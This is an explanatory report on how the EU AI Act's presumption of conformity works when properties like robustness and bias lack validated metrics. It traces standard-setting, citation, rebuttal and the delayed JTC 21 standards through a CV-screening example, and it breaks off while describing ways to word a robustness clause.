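# Presumption of Conformity When AI Properties Cannot Yet Be Measured Well

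## What it means to presume that a product meets the law

A presumption of conformity is a legal rule that if a product follows a recognised technical standard, authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The European Union has used this rule to regulate physical goods since 1985. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies the rule to AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and education. The rule saves companies and authorities from having to work out from scratch whether each product meets the law. It also makes that judgement depend heavily on the standard, and AI standards have to cover properties, such as robustness and bias, that specialists do not yet know how to measure well.

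Suppose a company sells software that screens CVs. The software compares each application with the job description and with records of earlier hiring, then gives the recruiter a ranked shortlist. The Act calls the company the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market. The employer that uses the software is the deployer. The software is a high-risk AI system, meaning one that the Act subjects to its main requirements because of its use. The Act's list of such uses, *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications". Guidance on the European Commission's *Employment* page discusses nearly the same product. Recruiters can override that product's ranking, but the ranking is the main input to their decision, and it could push candidates of one gender, or candidates with disabilities, down the list or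 off it. Software that only organises CVs in a searchable database is not subject to the high-risk rules, because it has no material effect on who gets the job.

In the European Commission's text, *Article 15* requires this provider's system to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". *Article 10* requires the provider to examine its data for biases that are likely to harm people's safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. *Article 9* requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before the product goes on sale. None of these articles gives a number or names a test, so they leave open whether it is enough for the software to agree with experienced recruiters nine times out of ten, and how far, if at all, a candidate's rank may fall when the same CV arrives in a two-column layout.

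The Act leaves such questions to technical standards. Those standards are late, which is one reason the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for systems like this one from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Who writes what

The division of labour between law and standards goes back to a 1985 resolution of the Council, where ministers of the member states meet (Council, 1985). Its "New Approach" was meant to halt "the proliferation of excessively technical separate Directives for each product". Legislation would state only essential requirements, which describe in general terms the results a product must achieve. Standards organisations would write the technical specifications. These would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product that follows them meets the essential requirements. A producer who didn't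 follow the standards would have to prove conformity some other way.

The resolution attached two conditions. Standards must "offer a guarantee of quality" with regard to the essential requirements, and public authorities keep their responsibility for safety. Under the resolution, legislators should also word essential requirements precisely enough for certification bodies "straight away to certify products as being in conformity", even where no standard exists. It is hard to see how a certifier could do that when the AI Act requires "appropriate" robustness. Standards under the Act therefore have to settle a good part of what the goal is, as well as how to reach it, which is more than they had to do under the 1985 design.

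The New Legislative Framework, which the EU adopted in 2008, revised this system and still governs it. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that a manufacturer under the framework carries out a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark, and the product can circulate throughout the EU. For some products, an outside body does the check. Providers of CV-screening software do it themselves because, according to the European Parliament and Council, outside assessors currently handle only biometric systems among the uses in Annex III.

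A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Two such organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the AI standards. In its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission describes the drafting as a private activity in which its staff only observe and advise. A finished standard gains its legal effect through citation, when the Commission has reviewed it and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, it is up to public authorities to disprove conformity.

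Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, but Gornet and Maxwell argue that a company can hardly avoid using them if it wants to stay competitive, because the alternatives are so slow and costly. The presumption of conformity is a type of safe harbour, a rule that fully or partly protects a firm from liability or enforcement if it followed a named standard or framework.

### What the AI Act asks for

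Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 17 adds a duty about how the provider runs its organisation. Some of these provisions require the provider to do or write something, which an inspector can check by reading files. Others require the system to have a certain property, which someone has to measure.

| Article | What it asks, in plain words | Procedure or property |
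|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify risks, reduce them, test, and repeat this throughout the system's life | Procedure, except that the remaining risk must be acceptable |
| 10, data | Control the collection and preparation of data, look for biases and act on them, use data that represent the people concerned | Both: the controls are procedure, representativeness is a property of the data |
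| 11, technical documentation | Before sale, write a file that lets authorities judge whether the system complies | Procedure |
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Property, and an easy one to check |
| 13, transparency | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, and supply instructions | Mostly property |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it | Property, of the system and its users together |
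| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and hold it throughout the system's life | Property |
| 17, quality management | Keep written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, from design control to incident reports | Procedure |

A process requirement tells a firm what to do or document without setting a result that the system must reach. The European Commission's text of *Article 17* consists almost entirely of such requirements. For example, it requires procedures for testing the system before, during and after development, and a statement of how often the tests take place. A provider can meet all these requirements and still sell software that ranks people badly. The duty still has some value, because a firm with a testing schedule is more likely to notice the bad rankings.

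The rules on bias are largely procedural. Article 10 requires an examination for biases and "appropriate measures" against any that are found, but it sets no limit on the bias that may remain. Explainability, the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a given output, has no article of its own and is covered mainly by the duties on transparency and oversight.

The presumption does not apply equally to all of these articles. *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which creates the presumption, refers for high-risk systems to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which contains Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, so that reference does not include it. Even within Section 2, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

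### Metric, threshold, reliability, validity

A metric is a defined procedure that turns observations into a number. With a clinical thermometer, the procedure is to put the probe under the tongue, close the mouth, wait for the signal, and read the display. A threshold is the value at which the verdict changes, commonly 38 °C for a fever.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result, including when different people or laboratories make them. Two nurses with two thermometers should get nearly the same figure for the same patient. Validity is the degree to which the number reflects the property it is meant to measure, here the temperature inside the body. A metric can be reliable without being valid. If a clinic checks visitors' foreheads in an icy entrance hall, every thermometer may show 36.2 °C for a feverish visitor because the wind has cooled the skin,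 and taking more readings will not correct the error.

Instrument makers and doctors established long ago how a thermometer's reading relates to a patient's condition. AI has no comparable history, and the legislators knew that methods for measuring accuracy and robustness still needed work. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, points to the EU's existing law on measuring instruments and says that the Commission should encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for AI systems. Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, repeats the instruction.

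Suppose the provider of the CV software reports an accuracy of 92 percent. It ran the software on a thousand old applications and counted how often the software's verdict matched the recruiters' decision at the time. Any laboratory with the same software and the same data will also get 92 percent, so the metric is reliable. But it measures agreement with past recruiters. If those recruiters regularly overlooked good candidates from some group, software that copies their mistake will score higher than software that corrects it. Article 10 requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", but it doesn't require evidence that those assumptions hold.

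### What a pass is worth

A presumption turns a test result into a legal conclusion. A pass is evidence for that conclusion only if products that meet the requirement pass more often than products that do not. If robust and fragile CV systems pass at the same rate, a pass is no evidence of robustness. The presumption still arises legally, because it depends on the standard having been cited and the provider having followed it.

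This arrangement works well when the test is good. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, give the example of a specification the Commission itself wrote for medical tests that detect conditions such as HIV or SARS-CoV-2. It sets how many experiments the manufacturer must run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which metrics to record and which thresholds the product must exceed. The manufacturer therefore knows exactly what to do, and passing is evidence of how the product performs.

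Pouget and Zuhdi observe that AI standards tend to concentrate on governance, transparency and human control and to stay vague on technical matters. They attribute this to the technology. Engineers cannot take a machine-learning system apart and check each component against its intended behaviour, as they can with conventional software. They have to rely on testing the whole system, and tests reveal little about situations that the testers did not think of.

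A presumption of conformity has uses besides identifying products that meet the law. Firms can know in advance what will suffice, and products can cross borders without a new inspection at each one. These benefits may justify a modest test, but they aren't evidence that the test works, because they would exist even if it didn't.

### No metric, conflicting metrics, unvalidated metrics

The complaint that nobody can measure AI properties well covers three different situations, and each needs a different remedy.

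In established sectors, assessors rate each hazard by likelihood and severity, with severity ranging from temporary discomfort to permanent impairment or death. No agreed scale exists for harm to a fundamental right, such as a discriminatory rejection for a job. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, existing risk management standards leave firms to document the consequences and decide what is acceptable, with no useful guidance on how. Without a metric, a standard can impose little beyond process requirements unless a public authority sets a number. Pouget and Zuhdi imagine the Commission ruling that, for systems that evaluate job candidates, a consistent 20 percent gap in scores between protected groups calls for further investigation. Gornet and Maxwell doubt that any number would be enough. They argue that whether someone has violated a right depends too much on context for a technical standard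 to certify, and that a judge is needed. If they are right, better metrics will not close this part of the gap.

Metrics for bias often conflict. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply, and that 50 in one group and 30 in the other are qualified. Software that shortlists exactly the qualified applicants treats qualified people in both groups alike, but it selects 50% of one group and 30% of the other. It could equalise those rates only by rejecting qualified people or shortlisting unqualified ones. Someone with the authority to do so has to choose between these two kinds of equality, because better measurement cannot resolve the conflict.

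Some metrics exist but nobody has validated them, including many used to test robustness. A provider can misspell words and rearrange the layout in a set of test CVs, then report how far the rankings move. Other laboratories can reproduce that number, but there is no evidence that steady rankings on the test set predict steady rankings on the CVs that applicants will send next year. The word "robustness" may also mean different things in law and in machine learning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) sets out to bridge a gap between the Act's terminology and machine-learning research.

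Researchers can in principle supply the missing evidence by comparing test scores with what happens in use. But an unvalidated metric is easy to mistake for a validated one, because it already has a procedure, a number and a pass mark. By the time better evidence arrives, firms may have built their testing around the old method. This can lead to lock-in, where the old method persists because switching is costly, even when a better one exists.

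## How a technical standard gains legal force in the EU and how far it protects

A test in a technical standard gains legal force in seven steps, from a request by the European Commission to citation in the Official Journal. People at almost every step could notice if nobody has validated the test, but only the Commission, near the end, has a legal duty to assess the standard's content, which it does by comparing the standard with the AI Act and its own request.

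### From request to citation

The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It lists ten areas, including data, accuracy and robustness, and replaces a request that the Commission issued in 2023, before the Act was final. No test methods exist at this stage, but the Commission could have required evidence that future methods are valid, and it barely did. Standards must contain testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" only "where applicable". On accuracy, they must require providers to select and declare metrics and "validate the effectiveness" of those metrics, which leaves the validation to each provider. On robustness, the Commission asked only for specifications that cover every element of Article 15(4), the paragraph on errors, faults and feedback loops.

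Standards must also take account of the state of the art. The European Commission defines this as a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and is accepted in the profession as good practice. It need not include research that is still experimental, so providers do not have to adopt a newly published metric. But a metric may qualify because it is widely used, while a study showing its weakness is disregarded as too new.

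JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, does the drafting. Its experts join through their national standards bodies and are the people most likely to know if a test lacks validation. Several EU officials attend the meetings as "European Counsellors", and the European Commission expects them to spot quality problems early. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, draw on earlier legal scholarship to argue that well-resourced international companies do most of the work, while civil society groups and academics are often mere observers. One exception is the consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed from the start to EN 18286, a standard on quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A company that already runs a certain test has an interest in seeing it in the standard,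 and may also hold the best data on whether it works, which the request doesn't oblige it to share.

CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every three months. The reports must cover who took part, whether the drafts respect fundamental rights and data protection law, how the committee used the work of the telecommunications standards body ETSI, and how it tried to meet the Act's objectives, but they need not cover whether anyone has validated the tests.

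In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. A committee that distrusts a test can therefore use "should" to recommend it without requiring it.

Each harmonised standard has an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to provisions of the Act. The annex must also list relevant requirements that the standard leaves out or covers only in part. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check this mapping, according to Bisconti and Galisai. Suppose a clause requires the provider to choose a robustness metric suited to the product and record the result. A careful consultant might ask whether any such metric predicts failures in use, but can match the clause to Article 15(4) and complete the mapping without an answer.

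The national standards bodies then collect comments on the draft in a public enquiry and later hold a formal vote on it. For EN 18286, the enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286*, and the vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The enquiry is the best chance for outsiders to comment, since a measurement specialist with no seat on the committee can read the draft and object to a test. But commenting is voluntary, and the request does not require the voting bodies to examine validity. Some drafts may also skip the vote, because in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed AI drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a CEN-CENELEC notice.

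The Commission must then assess whether the finished document complies with the request, which is the only mandatory check of its content. It cites a standard that "satisfies the requirements which it aims to cover". Read strictly, those words would require the Commission to check whether CV-screening software that passes the robustness clause is robust. The Commission's FAQ describes a less demanding check of whether standards "accurately reflect the legal provisions". A clause can address everything that Article 15(4) mentions and still prescribe a test that separates robust from fragile software no better than chance. The Commission can demand trials or field data before it cites such a clause, but neither the Act nor the request specifies any evidence that it must see.

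Citation by the Commission is the last step in giving a standard legal force. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision. Because that standard deals with how a firm organises itself, its quick passage is little guide to how the Commission would treat a doubtful robustness test. The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, which withholds the presumption of conformity from part of it. That would suit a standard that is sound on logging, for example, but weak on robustness.

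### "To the extent that those standards cover those requirements"

Article 40 limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements a standard covers, so a provider can follow a standard on data and gain no presumption on robustness. The version of the article on artificialintelligenceact.eu also allows for conformity with only "parts" of a standard.

It is harder to say what "cover" means. Suppose a standard requires the provider of CV software to test it with misspelt words and three page layouts, and Annex Z lists this clause as corresponding to the whole of Article 15(4). On one reading, the standard covers the whole requirement because the annex lists it that way and the Commission has cited the standard. On a narrower reading, it covers only misspellings and those three layouts, since passing the test doesn't show how the software handles, for instance, CVs that applicants have translated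 from another language.

The broader view, that the presumption arises from the citation and the annex, is more likely to be right. On this view, a weak test matters only when an authority tries to rebut the presumption. The narrower view is intuitive, but it would defeat much of the presumption's purpose, because each provider would have to prove again that the standard's test was adequate. The broader view also fits the Act's enforcement rules better. When a national authority reports a system that breaks the rules, it must indicate whether the cause lies in "shortcomings in the harmonised standards", according to the text of Article 79 on ai-act-law.eu. This assumes that a system can follow a cited standard, enjoy the presumption and still break the law.

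Much then depends on how honestly and exactly the annex states what the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely. A clause that tells the provider to choose a metric and justify the choice also protects less than one with a fixed test, because an authority can challenge the justification and argue that the provider never properly followed the standard, so the presumption never arose.

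### Does the presumption reach quality management?

The 2026 amendment did not change Article 40(1), so its presumption still refers only to Section 2, not to Section 3, which contains Article 17. But the European Parliament and Council added a subparagraph to Article 40(2) requiring the Commission to request standards that facilitate "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3 and with EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. The legislators seem to have assumed that a presumption for Section 3 is possible.

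Even so, the new subparagraph only specifies what the Commission must order, and it concerns products covered by two sets of law. It does not require any authority to presume conformity. On the plain wording, the presumption still does not cover Article 17, although a court could read the amendment as a sign that the legislators meant to include it.

This leaves EN 18286 in an odd position, since it is the first standard CEN and CENELEC approved under the Act and its main subject is Article 17. A provider who follows it has good evidence of a proper quality management system, but on the plain wording the burden of proof does not shift. The standard could still support a presumption for Article 11 on technical documentation, which is in Section 2, because the European Commission asked for the quality management standard in particular to help cover that article.

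### Presumptions without an AI standard

The European Commission describes the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards", which is true compared with codes of practice. But the Act has other routes to it, including common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself. The European Commission's *Article 42* contains three more.

Under Article 42(1) of the AI Act, authorities presume that a system meets Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting in which it will operate. Article 10(4) itself requires data that take account of that setting, so the condition nearly repeats the requirement. The provider needs no standard, certificate or citation to rely on the presumption. For example, CV-screening software for Dutch hospitals might learn from those hospitals' past hiring decisions. Its data would reflect the setting well, including any prejudice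 in those decisions. The presumption does not cover the separate duty in Article 10 to look for bias, but a provider might easily assume that it does.

Under Article 42, a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme also creates a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* reproduces the legislators' explanation that this does not affect the requirements on robustness and accuracy. The article's third paragraph, which the 2026 amendment added, concerns systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. If they satisfy the conditions of that law, authorities must "deem" them compliant with Article 15 on cybersecurity. Lawyers usually treat "deemed" as stronger than "presumed" because it cannot be rebutted, although an authority can still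 dispute whether the system satisfies the conditions.

### When following a standard removes the outside check

For biometric systems, such as face recognition, a harmonised standard shifts the burden of proof and also affects who may check the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider that has applied harmonised standards in full may choose to check its own system. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. A notified body is required when no standard or common specification exists, when the provider followed a standard only in part, and, for the restricted part only, when the Commission cited the standard with a restriction.

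For biometric systems, a weak test in a standard both creates a presumption that the system is robust and removes the notified body, the only outsider who would otherwise have examined that particular system before sale. A restriction on the weak clause would bring the notified body back for the part of the standard that is least trustworthy, so restrictions are more useful for biometrics than for most other systems.

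For the other uses in Annex III, including CV screening, providers check their own products whether or not a standard exists. Berendt and colleagues object that such self-certification contradicts basic principles of independent oversight. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, taking into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies are available. Products covered by other EU safety laws follow the assessment procedures in those laws. Where such a law lets manufacturers skip outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards, the AI Act allows this for high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements of Section 2.

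### Proving that a compliant system isn't compliant

The burden of proof lies with public authorities, but the Commission has not always described the presumption as open to challenge. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, it wrote that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Article 40, however, uses the word "presumed", and the reporting duty in Article 79 would make little sense if nobody could rebut the presumption. The Act does not state how much evidence an authority needs to rebut it.

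Suppose the CV software passes the standard's robustness test, in which misspellings move candidates by an average of two places in a list of a hundred. An authority runs its own test with translated CVs and finds an average shift of fifteen places. The provider can reply that nobody has shown that the authority's test predicts failures in real hiring either, that fifteen places may be harmless if those candidates still reach an interview, and that the Commission has cited only the standard's test. If no one has validated either test, the authority has shown that the tests disagree but not which is right, and the provider wins because the authority bears the burden of proof.

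An authority can check a fever thermometer against a more accurate instrument. No such reference instrument exists for AI, which makes the presumption of conformity hard to rebut. The same gap in knowledge that makes the standard's test doubtful also leaves the authority without the means to prove it wrong. This may be the most troubling feature of the arrangement, because the presumption is hardest to challenge where the evidence behind it is weakest.

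An authority can work around the problem in three ways. It can use the provider's files to show that the provider did not follow the standard, which requires no new metric. It can rerun the prescribed test to show that the reported result was wrong. Or it can look at what happened in use, for example by comparing the software's rankings with the later job performance of people the employer hired despite a low rank. This last approach takes time and data, and the harm occurs before the authority can show it.

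Outsiders have been able to help more easily since 5 March 2024, when the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations had asked the European Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety, and the Commission had refused, mainly to protect copyright. The Court held that an overriding public interest justified disclosure. In its AI request, the Commission acknowledges that people may also use the EU's access-to-documents rules to obtain the AI standards. A researcher can then read the exact test that supports a presumption and look for flaws in it. However, the acknowledgement concerns adopted standards, so this access comes after the enquiry and the vote.

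### Orders against systems on the market

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that police products already on sale. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it against all the requirements of the Act, whether or not the provider followed a standard. If the system does not meet them, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the provider does not comply, the authority bans or restricts the system nationally and reports the measure to the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified.

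The 2026 amendment made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising the CV software if one company makes both the software and the general-purpose model it is built on. The European Parliament and Council also confirmed that equality bodies and similar institutions can obtain the provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority. These bodies may be better at recognising discrimination in a test report than an authority whose experience is with products such as lifts and household appliances.

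Article 82 lets an authority act against an AI system without rebutting the presumption. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82*, the authority may find that a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. It must first consult the national body that protects fundamental rights. It then requires the provider or another responsible company to remove the risk, and the Commission reviews whether the measure is justified. For the CV software, evidence that it keeps ranking candidates with disabilities below equally qualified candidates could be enough, and the authority need not prove that the standard's robustness or bias tests are bad.

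Article 82 is a limited remedy for weak standards. The authority still has to demonstrate a risk, which is hard when applicants rarely know why they were rejected. The order applies to only one system, so competing systems that passed the same test keep their presumption of conformity. The article also provides no way to refer the standard itself for review.

### Challenging the standard

Under Article 81, if another member state objects to a national measure, or the Commission thinks it contrary to EU law, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified, normally within six months of the authority's notification. According to Springlex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure*, if the Commission upholds the measure and the fault lies in the standard, it must start the formal objection procedure in Article 11 of the EU's standardisation regulation. A member state or the European Parliament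 can also start this procedure directly, by explaining in detail why the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

Berendt and colleagues point out that neither the Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. A formal objection only obliges the Commission to reconsider, and once a standard has been cited, that means reconsidering its own decision. The objector also faces a milder version of the authority's problem, because it must explain what is wrong with a test that may have no proven replacement. But it doesn't have to prove that any particular product fails. An argument that nobody has validated the test would be relevant to a formal objection, but would probably not be enough in a dispute over a single system.

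In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), decided in 2016, the Court of Justice held that a cited harmonised standard is "part of EU law" (quoted by Berendt and colleagues), even though a private organisation writes it. An Irish builder had bought crushed stone for the foundations of a youth centre in Dublin, and sued the supplier under Irish sales law when the floors and walls cracked. A harmonised standard existed for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked what effect it had. The ruling means that the Court of Justice can interpret a disputed clause in a standard, and its interpretation holds in every member state. Interpreting a clause does not settle whether its test is any good, and Berendt and colleagues cite critics who complain that the Court does not review the validity of standards.

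### Contracts and compensation

*James Elliott* also limits what a presumption protects against. The Court ruled that the Irish court did not have to apply the presumption when it decided whether the stone was of proper quality under the contract. The presumption was meant to let products circulate in the EU, and national sales law could set its own test of quality. If judges apply the same reasoning to the AI Act, an employer who buys CV software that doesn't work can sue the provider even if the software meets every standard.

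Product liability law gives injured people a separate claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. A court may presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements. The directive has no matching presumption that a product is sound if it follows a harmonised standard, although compliance may still influence a judge. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient harmed by a medical AI system could claim compensation, but a job applicant could not claim for discrimination alone.

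The applicant would turn to discrimination law. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, EU equality directives require the employer to prove that there was none. An employer can therefore have to prove that a ranking was not discriminatory even when a market surveillance authority must presume that the software that produced it is lawful. The provider's certificate of conformity would be weak evidence for the employer if the standard's bias test had never been validated.

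### Why the Code of Practice gives no presumption

The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and often serve as the basis for other products. Their providers can follow a Code of Practice that the Commission has endorsed. Article 40 would give these providers a presumption of conformity only if they followed a cited harmonised standard, and the Code is not one. It did not go through the national standards bodies' enquiry and vote, and the Commission has not cited it under the standardisation regulation. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council state that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They therefore no longer thought the Commission needed the power to approve a code by a formal implementing act, and removed it.

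A provider may still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. If one of the Code's methods for evaluating models turns out to be poor, the Commission can question the provider's evidence without having to disprove a presumption. It must also monitor whether the Code achieves its objectives, and it can revise its assessment without waiting for a standards committee to agree on a replacement.

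## What the AI Act standards contain and which ones are late

By late October 2026 the European Commission had cited one harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. All the other standards were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service updates. A provider of CV-screening software can therefore follow a recognised standard for quality management, but it has none for testing the software for robustness or bias.

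### Where each standard stands

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) edits a newsletter for JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards. The February 2026 issue, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), describes the drafts one by one. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from July, lists the main ones. The table combines these two sources with the published draft on risk management and the project pages of DIN, the German standards body. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

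| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | At public enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging (joint project with the international standards bodies) | 12 | Public enquiry until 10 February 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1, -2 and -3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12, 13, 14 | One joint draft in February 2026, three separate drafts by July |
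| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | 10 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | Separate project since 4 August 2026 |
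| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15 | Separate project since 4 August 2026 |

Even the draft quality management standard failed its public enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026. Too few national standards bodies voted for it, whether votes are counted by country or weighted by population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, and ETUC reports that the committee set aside five days in London in March for the disputed ones. Because the draft failed, the revised text had to pass a formal vote that could otherwise have been skipped.

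Drafting on accuracy and robustness began well before August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the accuracy project, and DIN gives the same date for robustness, but a joint draft on both subjects already existed as prEN 18229-2. The working group circulated a revised version in December 2025, dealt with the last objections on 28 and 30 January, and was about to send the text to the Commission. By July Portail Qualité was using the number prEN 18229-2 for transparency and had no entry for accuracy or robustness, although its list covers only major standards. The committee seems to have split the joint draft and restarted the two halves as new projects. Neither DIN nor Portail Qualité gives a reason, and it is unclear how much of the old text has survived.

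### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. A new request in June 2025 moved it to August 2025, which they also missed. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models as of October 2026.

The duties for high-risk systems were meant to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended these dates to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the regulation. The Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, but that date is provisional until checked against the Official Journal.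 The new deadlines are fixed calendar dates, so they don't depend on the date of adoption.

EN 18286 took effect 349 days after its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. If the robustness standard moves at the same speed, its enquiry must open by 18 December 2026, even with the extra time, for the standard to be in force when the duties for CV software begin. Opening on that date would leave the provider no time to run the tests before the deadline. A draft that passes its enquiry could go faster, since it can skip the formal vote. For AI in regulated products, the same calculation gives August 2027 as the latest opening date.

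If the standard is late again, the duties apply anyway, and the provider has no presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was worried about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help providers prepare, but it wouldn't shift the burden of proof.

### Do procedural standards arrive first?

The standard on how a firm should organise itself came first. The risk management standard, which is also largely procedural, had reached public enquiry by May 2026, while the work on accuracy and robustness received new project numbers in August. The record only partly supports the explanation that the committee finishes the procedural standards first because nobody knows how to write the others.

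In January 2026 the joint draft on accuracy and robustness was about three weeks behind the joint draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, so at that point problems with measurement had not put it far behind the rest. Logging is easy to check, yet by October the Commission had not cited a logging standard either. The quality management draft failed its enquiry, even though its subject requires hardly any measurement of AI systems.

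Workload could explain much of the delay. Portail Qualité counted 35 standards and other documents under development in JTC 21 in July 2026. One working group, on "foundational and societal aspects", is responsible for all five parts of the series that covers logging, transparency, oversight, accuracy and robustness. A different group handles quality management, along with risk management and conformity assessment. A group with five related drafts would probably finish later than a group with three, even if every metric were settled.

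Disputes about scope may also have contributed to the delay. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, reported in 2024 in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that the committee was behind schedule, partly because its members often struggled to agree on which projects to start and what each should include. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. According to the European Commission, the main problems were how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The last two have nothing to do with metrics. The split of two joint drafts into five is what one would expect from a committee fixing its structure, and it would have taken time whatever the subject.

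The drafters of the quality management standard could also draw on existing standards for other regulated products, which the JRC considered more useful than ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in organisations. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 because it has a different concept of risk and a different overall aim. No similar standards exist for the robustness of software that ranks people.

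A single cited standard is too little to establish a pattern, and workload, disputes and the lack of models would all have produced roughly the same order of arrival. The next year should help to distinguish between these explanations. The working group responsible for accuracy and robustness also handles transparency and human oversight, which went through the same kind of split. If the accuracy and robustness drafts now fall much further behind the other two, workload is a poor explanation and the difficulty of measurement is a better one. The order of arrival may also be a poor guide, because a robustness standard can arrive on time if its drafters leave the difficult measurement to the provider.

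### Three ways to write a robustness clause

Suppose a laboratory has the software rank 100 CVs, then misspells one word in fifty and has it rank them again. Candidates move eight places on average. Of the 20 originally shortlisted, 18 are still on the shortlist.

A standard can fix both the metric and the threshold. The clause might read, "The average change in rank under the misspelling test shall not exceed five places in a hundred." The software moves candidates by eight places on average, so it fails. If a competing product passes, it moved candidates by an average of five places or fewer on these CVs with these misspellings. Any laboratory can repeat the test, an authority can catch a false report, and an employer can compare products. But a pass doesn't show that five places is a sensible limit, or that the product can handle a CV in an unusual layout. A provider who knows the test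 in advance can also tune the software to it. The clause can't be used for a system that reads X-rays, because that system doesn't rank people.

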